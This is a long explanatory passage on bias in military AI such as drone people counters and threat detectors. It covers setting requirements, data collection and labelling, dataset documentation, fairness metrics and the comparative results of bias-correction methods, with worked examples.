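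The team begins by naming the people affected. An analyst and a commander will use the software, but the people in the image have far more at stake. They include children, wheelchair users and displaced families. An army can hardly consult the residents of a town it may attack, so the team might ask disability organisations, aid workers and refugees from the region instead.

It then lists the harms. If the software misses people, the commander's casualty estimate will be too low. If it reports people who aren't there (phantoms), an officer may call off a lawful attack, or analysts may learn to ignore the count. If it shows zero for a house the camera can't see into, someone may conclude the house is empty.

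Some of these harms lead to requirements that need no percentages. The software must mark the house "not visible" and never "0", which an inspector can check in an afternoon. It must also report "people" rather than "civilians", because a camera can often record that a person is present, but civilian status is a legal judgement. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, distinguish factual determinations, such as recognising a vehicle, from legal ones, such as deciding that it is a military objective.

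Next the team decides that missing a person is twenty times as bad as reporting one who isn't there. Engineers try three sensitivity settings on footage in which 70% of the people are adults on foot, 24% are children on foot and 6% use wheelchairs or crutches.

| | Low sensitivity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on foot missed | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Children on foot missed | 4% | 2% | 1% |
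| Wheelchair and crutch users missed | 20% | 11% | 5% |
| Phantoms per 100 real people | 3 | 12 | 45 |
| Penalty per 100 people (20 × missed + phantoms) | 74 | 49 | 63 |

The medium setting has the lowest penalty, but it misses about one in nine wheelchair and crutch users. The team therefore needs to set limits for each type of error and each group, as well as ranking the settings by penalty. Trained analysts working without the software missed about 5% of each group in the same footage, so the team requires the software to do no worse for any group. It also allows at most 15 phantoms per 100 real people, the most that analysts can check in the time available. The software fails at every setting because the low and medium settings exceed the first limit and the high setting exceeds the second.

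The team then assigns an owner to each limit, because setting one involves an ethical decision. If the team had judged a missed person to be fifty times as bad as a phantom, rather than twenty, the high setting would have had the lowest penalty. Whoever chose twenty should sign that decision. The owner needs the authority to refuse delivery, which rules out a supplier's manager whose bonus depends on delivering. The Defense Innovation Board counts people who define requirements among those responsible for a system, and warns that organisations often trace responsibility only after something has gone wrong. Its draft principle also made people responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, but the department left that word out of the version it adopted. Naming an owner partly makes up for that omission.

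Finally, the team defines the evidence that would show compliance. The finished requirement might read:

> In daylight drone video of towns in the planned area of operations, the software must miss no more than 5% of the visible people in each of the three groups, and make no more than 15 false detections per 100 real people. Testers independent of the supplier must show this on footage that the supplier has not seen, with enough people from each group to support the result. They must repeat the test after any retraining and before any use in another region.

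The team could now collect more images of wheelchair and crutch users and retrain the model. It could instead let the software add people to an analyst's count but never remove any, or it could abandon the project.

### Keeping legal and ethical demands apart

The team could choose 5% or 4%, but it doesn't have the same freedom with a legal duty. Sari and Evans argue that Britain's Ministry of Defence should treat legal and ethical demands as distinct, and that its guidance for developers neglects the law. The section on law and ethics in Joint Service Publication 936 has almost 50 paragraphs on ethical questions and three on legal matters.

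Sari and Evans are particularly worried about industry. Companies develop many military AI products on their own initiative, and the law of armed conflict doesn't oblige them to make products that comply with it. A firm could follow all the ethical guidance and still deliver a system that raises serious legal problems. The ministry would then have to pay for an expensive redesign or risk breaking the law. Sari and Evans want the ministry to work out, early in development, exactly what its legal obligations require and to tell companies in detail.

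Working out the obligations is the hard part because many rules are deliberately general, and states have disagreed about some of them for decades. For example, whether a wounded soldier has stopped fighting depends on what a reasonable fighter would conclude in the circumstances. A ministry can't reduce that judgement to a percentage, but it can specify what people need to make it. For the counting software, a legal list might require that the commander be able to see the images behind the count and learn which areas the camera didn't cover.

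The legal and ethical lists would overlap. SIPRI's view of groups missing from a dataset would put at least part of the protection for wheelchair users on the legal list. Separating the lists is still worthwhile because a buyer may waive an ethical limit but not a legal one. The separation matters even more to companies selling to the US military, whose new contract terms leave little room for restrictions that go beyond the law.

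### Deciding not to build

Campaigners argue that no error rate would make some weapons acceptable. Stop Killer Robots bases its proposed ban partly on the argument that autonomous weapons reduce their human targets to data and let a machine decide who lives or dies, which it calls digital dehumanisation. More training photographs of a neglected group might make a weapon less likely to mistake a hunter for a fighter, but they wouldn't answer this objection, because a machine would still be choosing whom to kill.

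Supporters reply that well-designed systems could reduce harm to civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot needn't fire out of fear or anger, and could hold its fire at its own risk where a soldier would shoot. The Defense Innovation Board expects AI to help armed forces comply with the law of war, and says one aim of the department's AI strategy is to reduce civilian casualties. The board also admits that AI makes mistakes no person would, such as mistaking a turtle for a rifle. It refers to the debate about self-driving cars, which might save thousands of lives overall but cause some deaths that a human driver would have avoided.

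The reply is convincing for software like the people counter, if tests show that it finds civilians whom analysts miss. Such software doesn't select anyone for attack, so the demand for a ban doesn't cover it. The reply is weaker for a weapon that selects people. Even if the weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, that would answer only the critics who object to its errors. Before a government asks engineers for an error rate, it has to decide whether it accepts the moral objection.

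That decision should come early, while the system is still a concept and nobody has spent much on it. Blanchard and colleagues mention proposals for ethics panels that could veto projects, which would let someone other than a project's manager stop it. The timing has mattered more for companies that sell to the US military since the January memo. Once a company has signed a contract that permits any lawful use, it can't rely on its own usage policy to forbid one it considers wrong.

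## Collecting, labelling and documenting the data

The team whose people counter missed too many wheelchair and crutch users could collect more images and retrain the model. To do that well, the team has to decide which place and people the data should cover, whom to sample and what to measure. It then has to label the images, check the labels, document the dataset and keep it up to date. Each step can introduce different errors, and some of the worst barely change the system's overall score.

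### Defining the place and the people

SIPRI recommends collecting recent data from the place where an army intends to use the system, rather than extrapolating from large general datasets. Smaller local datasets may also make it easier for users to notice bias. But many developers start from general datasets, whose images come mostly from rich countries. An estimated 89% of the images in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs used to train many object detectors, come from high-income economies and 3% from Africa, according to figures in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025). An army that adapted a COCO-trained detector for the Sahel would start with a model that had learned mostly from photographs taken in North America and Europe.

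Some groups are missing from almost every dataset. *WheelPose* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 704 open datasets of human movement, none of which showed people with disabilities playing sport, performing or doing everyday tasks. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau knew of no public dataset that showed people using a range of mobility aids outdoors in real conditions, so they made one with over 28,000 annotated images (*PMMA*, 2026).

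Their dataset fills a real but narrow gap. The people in it are graduate students acting out scenarios with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. The researchers filmed them on a single day in one Montreal car park, from a four-metre pole. Drones film people from much higher, and someone who has used a wheelchair for years may move quite differently from a student trying one briefly.

### Sampling, and what the average hides

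Suppose a detector misses 2% of the people in most groups, who make up 99% of the population, and 40% of wheelchair users, who make up the other 1%. These numbers are invented. The overall miss rate is

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40% = 2.38%, or about 2.4%.

If the developers cut the rate for wheelchair users to 2%, wheelchair users would be twenty times less likely to go undetected, but the overall rate would fall by less than 0.4 points, to 2%. Lowering the rate for everyone else from 2% to 1.6%, while doing nothing for wheelchair users, would reduce the overall rate slightly more. A team whose only target is the overall rate has no reason to prefer the first option, and will probably choose whichever is cheaper.

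Random sampling makes the fault hard to measure, even for a team that is looking for it. A random test set of 1,000 people would contain about ten wheelchair users, and the detector would miss about four of them. Four misses out of ten are compatible with a true miss rate from about 17% to 69%. The team would have to photograph about 50,000 people at random to find 500 wheelchair users. It makes more sense for the team to seek out wheelchair users, record how many it added, and report the detector's miss rate for them separately. Unlike reweighting, new pictures also give the model more to learn from.

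Studies of pedestrian detectors have found such gaps. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), an early test of eight detectors on four datasets, found significant bias against children. It also found gender gaps at night, but no overall difference between people with light and dark skin. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examined posture and visibility. Detectors missed more people when any joint was hidden, and performed worst when an obstacle such as a parked car hid the lower body. They may therefore also miss more wheelchair users, whose chairs often hide part of their legs.

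But more pictures don't always help. In the same study, the detectors missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent ones, even though people with straight elbows appeared three times as often.

A team can also misjudge which people it needs more pictures of. Xiang and colleagues built FHIBE, a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people who consented to its use in testing AI for bias. Person detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but more accurate for people with lighter skin on another dataset, FACET. The researchers traced much of the disagreement to other features of the images, including how much of the body was visible. Among images that showed most of the body, they found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by skin tone. Collecting more portraits of dark-skinned people in response to the FACET result would probably not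 have solved the main problem, which was partly hidden bodies.

### Choosing proxies

An error in a proxy indicator can be just as hard to notice. Suppose developers use phone activity to estimate how many civilians are present. In the town where they test the method, 80% of people carry an active phone, so the developers multiply the number of phones by 1.25. In a poorer village of 500 people, only 20% carry one. The software detects 100 phones and estimates that 125 people are present, a quarter of the actual population.

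The error would not be visible on the screen, so someone would find it only by counting the villagers in another way, for example from aerial images or an aid agency's records. A proxy that works in the town may not work in the village, so developers need to check it separately in each kind of place where people will use the system.

Some proxies are so familiar that developers may not realise they have chosen one. SIPRI mentions software that estimates a weapon's effects on people and treats the male body as typical of all bodies, which could lead it to underestimate the harm to children or pregnant women. Researchers also use proxies when they test for bias, often substituting skin tone for ancestry. Xiang and colleagues found much greater disparities between groups defined by both traits than between groups defined by only one, so a check based on skin tone alone would have understated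 them.

### Labels, and the people nobody marked

Labellers more often leave an object out than give it the wrong name, such as "rifle" for a walking stick. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had four public image collections relabelled, which researchers use to train and compare detectors. Workers marked every object they could find, in three rounds, and others drew a box around each one. At least eleven people then judged what each box contained. Finally, experts searched 500 or 600 images from each collection for objects that the old and new labels had missed.

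| Collection | Visible objects missing from the original labels | Missing after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |

The KITTI figure includes areas that the dataset's makers deliberately left unlabelled, so it partly reflects a labelling convention. Wrong names were much rarer, at 0.1% to 2.6% of the original labels. Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or in a crowd, which matters for drone video because people in it are often all three.

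Leaving a person unlabelled affects both training and testing. In training, the model learns to treat her as background. In testing, missing her isn't counted as an error. Suppose the test footage shows 100 wheelchair users and the detector finds 60 of them, so its true miss rate is 40%. If the labellers marked only 70, including all 60 that the detector found, its measured miss rate is 10 out of 70, or 14%. In this invented example, the detector missed everyone the labellers missed. That is extreme, but some overlap is likely because small and half-hidden figures are hard for both people and software to spot.

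The remedy is to have a second group label a sample without seeing the first group's labels. Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators tended to accept a suggested label in some of the datasets, though hardly at all in KITTI. They also found that automatic tools for detecting label errors, which had done well on artificial mistakes, struggled with real ones, so for now an audit needs people to look at the images.

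Good documentation can also expose errors. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) tests whether models can tell manual wheelchairs from powered ones. The researchers had to discard 75 test images from the Montreal dataset because the wheelchairs were labelled as powered but identified as self-propelled in the dataset's description. The benchmark's test set has only 194 images, so 75 wrong labels could have badly distorted the results, and without the description the researchers might never have noticed them.

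### Datasheets and how fully people complete them

A datasheet for a dataset gives written answers to standard questions about the data. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, modelling it on the datasheets that accompany electronic components. The questions cover the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance.

The most useful answers in a datasheet often concern who is missing from the data. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) explains that the firms collecting the photographs recruited only adults who could pass a short English test. A buyer who reads this will know that FHIBE can't show whether a detector misses children. The firms also excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four US states, and older people are under-represented. Participants could report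 a disability, but Sony, which made the dataset, publishes only the totals to protect participants, so users can't sort the images by disability to see whom a model misses.

Few datasets come with documentation this thorough. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked 100 popular datasets on four public sites against a list based largely on Gebru's questions. Very few provided more than half of the information. While 92% described the items they contained, only 19% gave the period of collection and 2% mentioned uses to avoid. None listed corrections. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards, which are similar documents, from the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, which hosted 24,065 datasets in March 2023.

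More recent audits show the same imbalance between technical details and the information that would reveal bias. According to *AdaQE-CG* (2026), dataset cards cover structure and collection fairly well but contain little about privacy, ethics or limitations. In *TEDI* (2025), Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues examined the documentation of 114 datasets that contain human voices. They counted a topic, such as consent, as covered if the documentation mentioned any aspect of it. Even by this standard, the documentation for datasets scraped from the internet or derived from older ones largely omitted privacy and consent.

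Labelling is poorly documented too. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 research papers on language technology. The papers described how labellers were recruited in 90% of the tasks, but mentioned training in only 19%. The instructions were released for 34%. Some labellers may have received training that the papers didn't mention, and the datasets were text rather than images. But an army buying a threat detector would need the labelling instructions above all, because they define what counts as hostile behaviour.

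Making authors fill in a form may not change much. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that reporting immediately improved substantially when the main language-technology conferences introduced a checklist in 2022. A deeper problem, raised in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), is that most documentation describes a dataset without measuring its quality. A datasheet could correctly state that 1% of the people in a dataset use wheelchairs without revealing that the labellers had overlooked a third of those people. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of people in each group and the error rate that an independent check found for each.

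The buyer should also ask when the pictures were taken, because nobody can judge data drift without knowing this. For a military system, a fixed annual update is probably too slow. A fresh sample should be taken when displaced families arrive or a new camera comes into use. The army should also keep the old version so that investigators can later find out what a model learned from. None of the 100 datasets in Rondina and colleagues' study came with an explanation of what happens to older versions.

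### Why military data is harder

Some of the behaviour that matters most in war is rare. SIPRI notes that datasets often contain too few examples of people surrendering. Suppose one clip of drone footage in 10,000 shows a surrender, and in one surrender out of ten the person doesn't raise their arms. A million clips would then contain 100 surrenders, only ten of them without raised arms. An army could hire actors to perform more surrenders, but they would follow a script. If the scriptwriter didn't know how people in the region surrender, the new clips would lack the same gestures.

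The correct label may also be unknown. Anyone can check whether a photograph shows a wheelchair, but labellers often can't tell whether a man in drone footage was a fighter. FHIBE avoids guessing at people's ancestry by using what they reported themselves, but an army usually can't ask the people it films. It may have to use past intelligence assessments as labels instead. If analysts wrongly recorded some civilians as fighters, the model will learn their mistake, and a test set drawn from the same records will count that mistake as correct.

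Developers can at least preserve the uncertainty in labels. Penquitt and colleagues kept the full spread of opinions about each object, so a later user can see, for example, that only seven of eleven people thought it was a bicycle. An army could record disagreement about "armed" or "hostile" in the same way. This helps with ambiguous images, but much less with shared assumptions. If all eleven analysts believe that a group of young men with rifles must be a patrol, they will all mislabel a hunting party as one.

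Secrecy removes another safeguard, outside review. Researchers could find the missing labels in COCO and the mislabelled wheelchairs because the images were public. Armies classify much of their footage, and SIPRI lists suppliers' industrial secrecy as a further obstacle. The experts it consulted thought operators should at least know what data the developers used, how they labelled it, how they trained the system and how it performed in tests. Investigators need the same information after an attack goes wrong.

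Commercial foundation models make this harder still. An army can document every image it uses to adapt such a model and still know almost nothing about the far larger collection the supplier first trained it on. Model documentation often doesn't help much. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the model equivalent of datasheets, and found that about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially.

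The buyer can still test how the model behaves. Xiang and colleagues tested two older models that connect images and text, CLIP and BLIP-2. CLIP disproportionately associated people of African ancestry with outdoor scenes. When the researchers asked BLIP-2 what crime the person in a photograph had committed, it produced toxic answers more often for people with darker skin and for those of African or Asian ancestry. An army that built a threat detector on such a model could import the association between skin colour and crime even if its own dataset contained no biased images.

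Such tests are worth doing, but they reveal only the associations that testers think to look for, and they don't show which training images are responsible. A government that required access to the training data of every system it bought would probably have to rule out many commercial foundation models.

### What representative data costs the people in it

Making a dataset more representative of a population requires collecting more information about that population. Bruun and Bo call this a major drawback because it could increase surveillance and reduce privacy for the people the data should protect. The danger is more serious than embarrassment or identity theft, because an army that records many religious gatherings so that its software won't mistake them for enemy activity also acquires a record of where a minority meets.

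FHIBE shows what it costs to collect images with consent. Its makers paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and released 10,318 of them, or roughly $30 per released image. They spent about another $450,000 on quality checks, legal work and a data platform. Participants can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the money. A defence ministry could easily afford this, but would find it much harder to obtain consent in enemy territory.

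How serious the conflict is depends on what the software has to recognise. Software that counts people needs aerial pictures of wheelchairs, local clothing and local streets, but not anyone's name or religion. Paid volunteers from the region, including refugees, could supply many of those pictures at a safe distance from the war. Software that infers hostility from phone use or daily routines needs data on how ordinary people there use their phones and spend their days, and an army can hardly collect that without watching large numbers of them.

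SIPRI also considers systems that judge behaviour to be the most vulnerable to bias. The systems that most need representative data are therefore often those where collecting it is most intrusive. For those systems, dropping the behavioural indicator may be better than expanding surveillance to try to make the indicator fair.

Even where more data would help, there may be a less intrusive fix. Xiang and colleagues found that face-verification models, which check whether two photographs show the same person, were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, and traced the gap to their more varied hairstyles. They suggest making the models less sensitive to changes of hairstyle, instead of collecting more faces from groups already under heavy scrutiny.

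### Synthetic wheelchair users

Computer-generated pictures seem to avoid privacy problems, and they can show situations that are rare or dangerous to film. Huang and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that such pictures can help. They took recorded and computer-generated human movements, fixed the figures' legs to a virtual wheelchair and used a game engine to produce sets of 70,000 labelled images. They then trained an existing model further on these images and tested it on 2,464 real pictures of wheelchair users from 84 YouTube videos.

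Extra training on synthetic people with wheelchairs raised the model's person-detection score from 35 to 69 out of 100. Training on synthetic people without them lowered it to 31, so the improvement came from the wheelchairs and not simply from having more pictures. Using photographs of real places as backgrounds gave worse results than using simple artificial textures.

However, the near-doubling overstates the benefit for a people counter. The score depends partly on how tightly the model draws a box around each person, and a counter doesn't need tight boxes. With a looser standard for the boxes, the score still rose from 71 to 91. The model also became worse at locating hips, which the wheelchair often hides.

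The score for people who appeared very small in the picture rose only from 0 to 3, a result that drone operators would find more worrying. The test used YouTube videos rather than aerial footage, so it can't show for certain how well the method would work from the air. An army would need to repeat the experiment with real drone images before relying on the method.

Synthetic data is a reasonable remedy when developers know what is missing and can model it accurately. They can do this fairly well for wheelchairs, but not for an unfamiliar gesture of surrender, because a programmer can't animate a gesture that nobody on the team has heard of. Even synthetic images of wheelchair users can leave people out. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes everyone has all four limbs, so their images show no one who has lost a leg, an injury that becomes more common in war.

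## Correcting bias during and after training

Even with better data, a detector may make more mistakes about some groups than others. Developers can reweight the training examples, change the training objective, or adjust the finished system's outputs. Each correction relies on a numerical measure of fairness, and a system that does well on one common measure often has to do badly on another.

### Three measures of fairness

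Suppose software flags people as fighters. Let A be a person's group, Y whether they are a fighter (1) or a civilian (0), and Ŷ whether the software flags them (1) or not (0). Then P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the software flags a member of group a.

Demographic parity requires the software to flag the same share of every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes two objections to demographic parity. A system can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another, as long as it flags the same percentage of each. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect system. If 10% of one group and 30% of another are fighters, a perfect detector would flag 10% and 30%. To flag 20% of each, it would have to flag 100 civilians per 1,000 members of the first group and miss 100 fighters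 per 1,000 of the second. One advantage of demographic parity is that it doesn't use Y, so developers can apply it when they don't trust the labels.

Equal error rates, which Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds, compare civilians with civilians and fighters with fighters:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same false positive rate (FPR), the share of civilians (Y = 0) whom the software wrongly flags, and the same false negative rate (FNR), the share of fighters (Y = 1) whom it misses. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the same FNR. In lending, where Y = 1 means that someone would repay, equal opportunity gives creditworthy people in every group the same chance of a loan.

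Calibration concerns the meaning of a score. Software that gives each person a score R between 0 and 1 is calibrated if, for every score r and every group a,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r.

For example, 70% of the people who score 0.7 should be fighters, whichever group they belong to. For software that only flags people, the nearest equivalent is for each group to have the same positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are fighters.

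Error rates and PPV both matter in targeting. A commander deciding whether a flag settles doubts about a person's status needs to know the PPV. An investigator who suspects that the software endangers civilians from one ethnic group more than others would compare the groups' false positive rates.

None of these measures depends on how the software reached its answer. Hardt and colleagues show why this matters with two lending scores. One uses a trait such as the language people speak at home, which reveals their group but doesn't itself affect whether they repay. The other uses wealth, which does affect repayment and happens to differ between the groups. The statistics for scores, outcomes and groups are identical in both cases, though many people would call only the first score unfair. An auditor who sees only a threat detector's flags, the labels and people's groups therefore can't tell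 whether the detector is reacting to a dialect or to something that makes a person dangerous.

### Why the measures conflict

An equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) links the error rates to PPV:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

where p is the base rate, here the share of a group who are fighters. Suppose that PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both of two groups, but the base rates are 10% and 30%. The table counts what happens to 1,000 people from each.

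| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 100 | 300 |
| Fighters flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Civilians flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
| Civilians | 900 | 700 |
| Share of civilians flagged (FPR) | 2.2% | 8.6% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a civilian in the second group is almost four times as likely to receive one. Developers could lower the second group's false positive rate to 2.2% in two ways. They could improve the software so that it flagged only 16 of that group's 700 civilians and still found 240 fighters, but PPV would then be 94% in that group and 80% in the other. Or they could keep PPV at 80% by letting the software miss 79% of the second group's fighters. The two groups can have the same PPV, false positive rate and miss rate only if their base rates are equal or the software never flags a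 civilian.

This conflict first drew wide attention in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In the data behind the 2017 paper, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the PPV and false negative rate were the same for both groups, then by the equation the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

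The equation takes the base rates as given, but they come from records, so part of the difference between 10% and 30% may only reflect where analysts watched more closely.

### Reweighting the examples

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts. Developers first count how often each combination of group and label occurs. They then give every example the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

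Each training example's weight is how common its combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common that combination actually is. During training, the program multiplies the penalty for each mistake by that example's weight.

Suppose one group makes up 20% of the data, half of all labels are "threat", and examples from that group labelled "threat" make up 16% of the data. Those examples get a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.16 = 0.625. The group's other examples, 4% of the data, get 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.04 = 2.5.

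| | Share of data | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group, "threat" | 16% | 0.625 | 10% |
| Group, "no threat" | 4% | 2.5 | 10% |
| Everyone else, "threat" | 34% | 1.18 | 40% |
| Everyone else, "no threat" | 46% | 0.87 | 40% |

Before weighting, 80% of the group's examples were labelled "threat", compared with 42.5% of everyone else's. After weighting, the figure is 50% for both, so the model is less likely to treat group membership as a sign of danger.

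Whether that's an improvement depends on where the 80% came from, which the data alone can't show. If analysts were too quick to label members of this group as threats, the weights correct some of that error. If the pictures came from a front line where most of the group's members in view were fighters, the weights make the group look less dangerous than it was there.

The weights also leave every label unchanged. A farmer wrongly labelled "threat" still trains the model to treat people like him as threats, though with a weight of 0.625. Mistakes among the "no threat" examples matter more than before, because each of those examples now counts two and a half times.

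Ferrara notes that corrections to the data work with almost any kind of model, but often come without strong guarantees about how much accuracy the model will lose.

### Changing what training aims for

With a fairness penalty, developers decide how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth. With a fairness constraint, they set the largest gap they will accept and look for the most accurate model within that limit:

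minimise error, subject to gap ≤ ε.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) turns this problem into a series of ordinary training runs. The program trains a model and measures the gap. If the gap exceeds the limit, the program increases the penalty for the mistakes responsible, such as missing people in the worse-served group, and trains again. It repeats this many times. The final system combines several models and picks one at random for each case. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of short guides to bias-correction methods, one software version of this approach allows a difference between two groups of up to twice the bound that developers enter, so a team that enters two percentage points may get a gap of four.

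Choosing randomly between two models can also close a gap without helping the worse-served group much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model errs on 5% of a large group and 9% of a small one, while another errs on 12% and 8%. If the system uses each model half the time, it errs on 8.5% of both groups. Compared with the first model, the small group's error rate has fallen by only half a percentage point, while the large group's has risen by three and a half. The random choice would be awkward in a weapon too, because two identical scenes could get different answers.

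Another approach ignores the gap and tries to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worst. In symbols, training looks for the model f that minimises

the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss of f in g.

One way to correct bias during training is to track each group's loss and give more weight to the group with the highest loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested this on photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed one on land. An ordinary model correctly classified 97.3% of test images overall but only 60% of those in its worst group, because it had partly learned to recognise the background. A threat detector trained mostly on images of fighters in the hills could similarly mistake shepherds there for fighters.

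The method failed at first on some of the data. A large neural network can fit every training example almost perfectly, so even the worst group's training loss falls to nearly zero, leaving nothing to improve. On celebrity photographs, where the smallest group was blond men, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. It improved when the researchers prevented a perfect fit by penalising large values inside the network or stopping training early. Early stopping raised worst-group accuracy on these photographs to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.8%. Reweighting the training examples probably has the same problem in a large network, because multiplying an error of zero by a weight of 2.5 still gives zero.

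Developers need to know the group of every training example, but the finished model works without group information, which is a major advantage in the field. Developers still have to think of the right groups beforehand. Sagawa and colleagues could separate waterbirds on land from the rest because they knew that the background might skew the model's predictions.

### Setting thresholds by group

Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and adjust the score at which it gives a positive answer. For example, a scanner at a military checkpoint might score people for hidden weapons, with guards searching everyone who scores above a threshold. Metal implants would also raise a person's score.

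| | Armed people searched | Unarmed people searched |
|---|---|---|
| No implant, threshold 0.6 | 80% | 10% |
| Implant, threshold 0.6 | 90% | 45% |
| Implant, threshold 0.75 | 80% | 25% |

Developers measure both rates for each group at every possible threshold, then choose a threshold for each. With a threshold of 0.75 for people with implants, the scanner finds the same share of armed people in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity. Needless searches of people with implants fall from 45% to 25%, but guards miss 20% of the armed people with implants, up from 10%.

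Equalized odds would also require the rate of needless searches to match. If no threshold makes the scanner as accurate for people with implants as for everyone else, the developers can only make it less accurate for everyone else. Guards could search 20% of the people without implants at random and apply a stricter threshold to the rest, one that flags 75% of those who are armed and 6.25% of those who aren't. They would then search 20% + 80% × 75% = 80% of the armed people and 20% + 80% × 6.25% = 25% of the unarmed ones. The two groups' error rates would be equal, but guards would needlessly search an extra 15 in every 100 unarmed people without implants. They would find no more weapons, and the change wouldn't help anyone with an implant.

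*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down, meaning that a system becomes more equal because a better-served group is made worse off, and notes that this doesn't directly benefit the worse-served group. In partial defence of their requirement, Hardt and colleagues argue that it moves the burden of poor classification from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to improve the system. This might work at the checkpoint, where long queues would push the commander to buy a better scanner. The argument is much less convincing for attacks, because the harm would fall on the civilians whom the software misidentifies, not on the army.

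Thresholds by group also require information about each person's group while the system is in use. People can tell a guard about an implant, but a drone's software would have to recognise a wheelchair before it could apply a more sensitive threshold to the person in it, and it recognises wheelchair users poorly. For ethnic groups, the software would have to infer people's ethnicity before assessing whether they were a threat, which could itself amount to adverse distinction. An army could instead set thresholds by place, such as using a more sensitive people counter near hospitals, but that would only work if its map of hospitals was up to date.

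### Results on tables and images

Comparative studies from 2026 show that corrections can work very well, but that the same method may help in one test and do harm in another. Li and colleagues tried eight established methods on records about income, credit and reoffending. In the COMPAS data, the differences between men and women in false positive and true positive rates averaged 25.9 percentage points without correction. A method that changes finished outputs to equalise error rates cut this average to 2.8 points, but accuracy fell from 64.6% to 60.9%. A method that adjusts the training data cut it to 5.1 points and raised accuracy slightly, to 65.1%, so making a model fairer doesn't always make it less accurate.

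Ferrara writes that corrections during training typically achieve the best balance between accuracy and fairness. Li and colleagues tested one such method and got inconsistent results. The method trains a second model to predict people's group from the first model's predictions, and trains the first to make this harder. On the COMPAS data it roughly halved the error gap between racial groups but widened the gap between men and women from 25.9 to 32.9 points. On the income data it brought the shares of men and women with a favourable prediction much closer together, but more than doubled the difference in how often the model correctly identified high earners, which a check of demographic parity alone would have missed.

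Images are closer to the military case. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared correction methods on seven image collections. They tuned the uncorrected model as carefully as the corrected ones, which many earlier studies had not done, and checked whether each correction left either group worse off.

Penalising the gap between groups made results worse for both groups on five of the seven datasets, and so did minimising the worst group's loss, though the declines were often small. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise wavy hair, the penalty narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women from 6.8 to 5.9 points. Accuracy for the worse-served group fell from 83.8% to 83.2%, and accuracy for the other group fell further. This is levelling down, and it would look like an improvement to someone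 who measured only the gap.

Random augmentation was the most dependable method, although it wasn't designed to correct bias. It adds variety to the training pictures, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. It left neither group worse off on any of the seven collections, and average accuracy rose on all of them. The accuracy gap between groups widened slightly on five, because the better-served group gained more. That is still the better outcome for software that detects people, because a wheelchair user is safer if it misses 8% of wheelchair users and 1% of others than if it misses 10% of both.

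Corrections also worked poorly on new images. Tan and colleagues tested one method, which retrains the last part of a network on balanced data, on seven image collections. On the images they used to choose its settings, the method appeared to avoid harming either group in all seven collections. On test images they had held back, it did so in only two. Both sets of images came from the same collections, so the correction would probably work even less well if an army moved the detector to another country.

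### Results on language models and vision-language models

Armies could use language models to summarise reports or sort information about possible targets, and developers have more ways to correct these models. They can retrain them, edit their internal numerical values, or add an instruction to avoid stereotypes. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of prompt with four kinds of training on seven models. One test question describes a jogger and a wheelchair user who share an office, and asks which of them is productive. The text gives no evidence either way, but Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta, chose the jogger.

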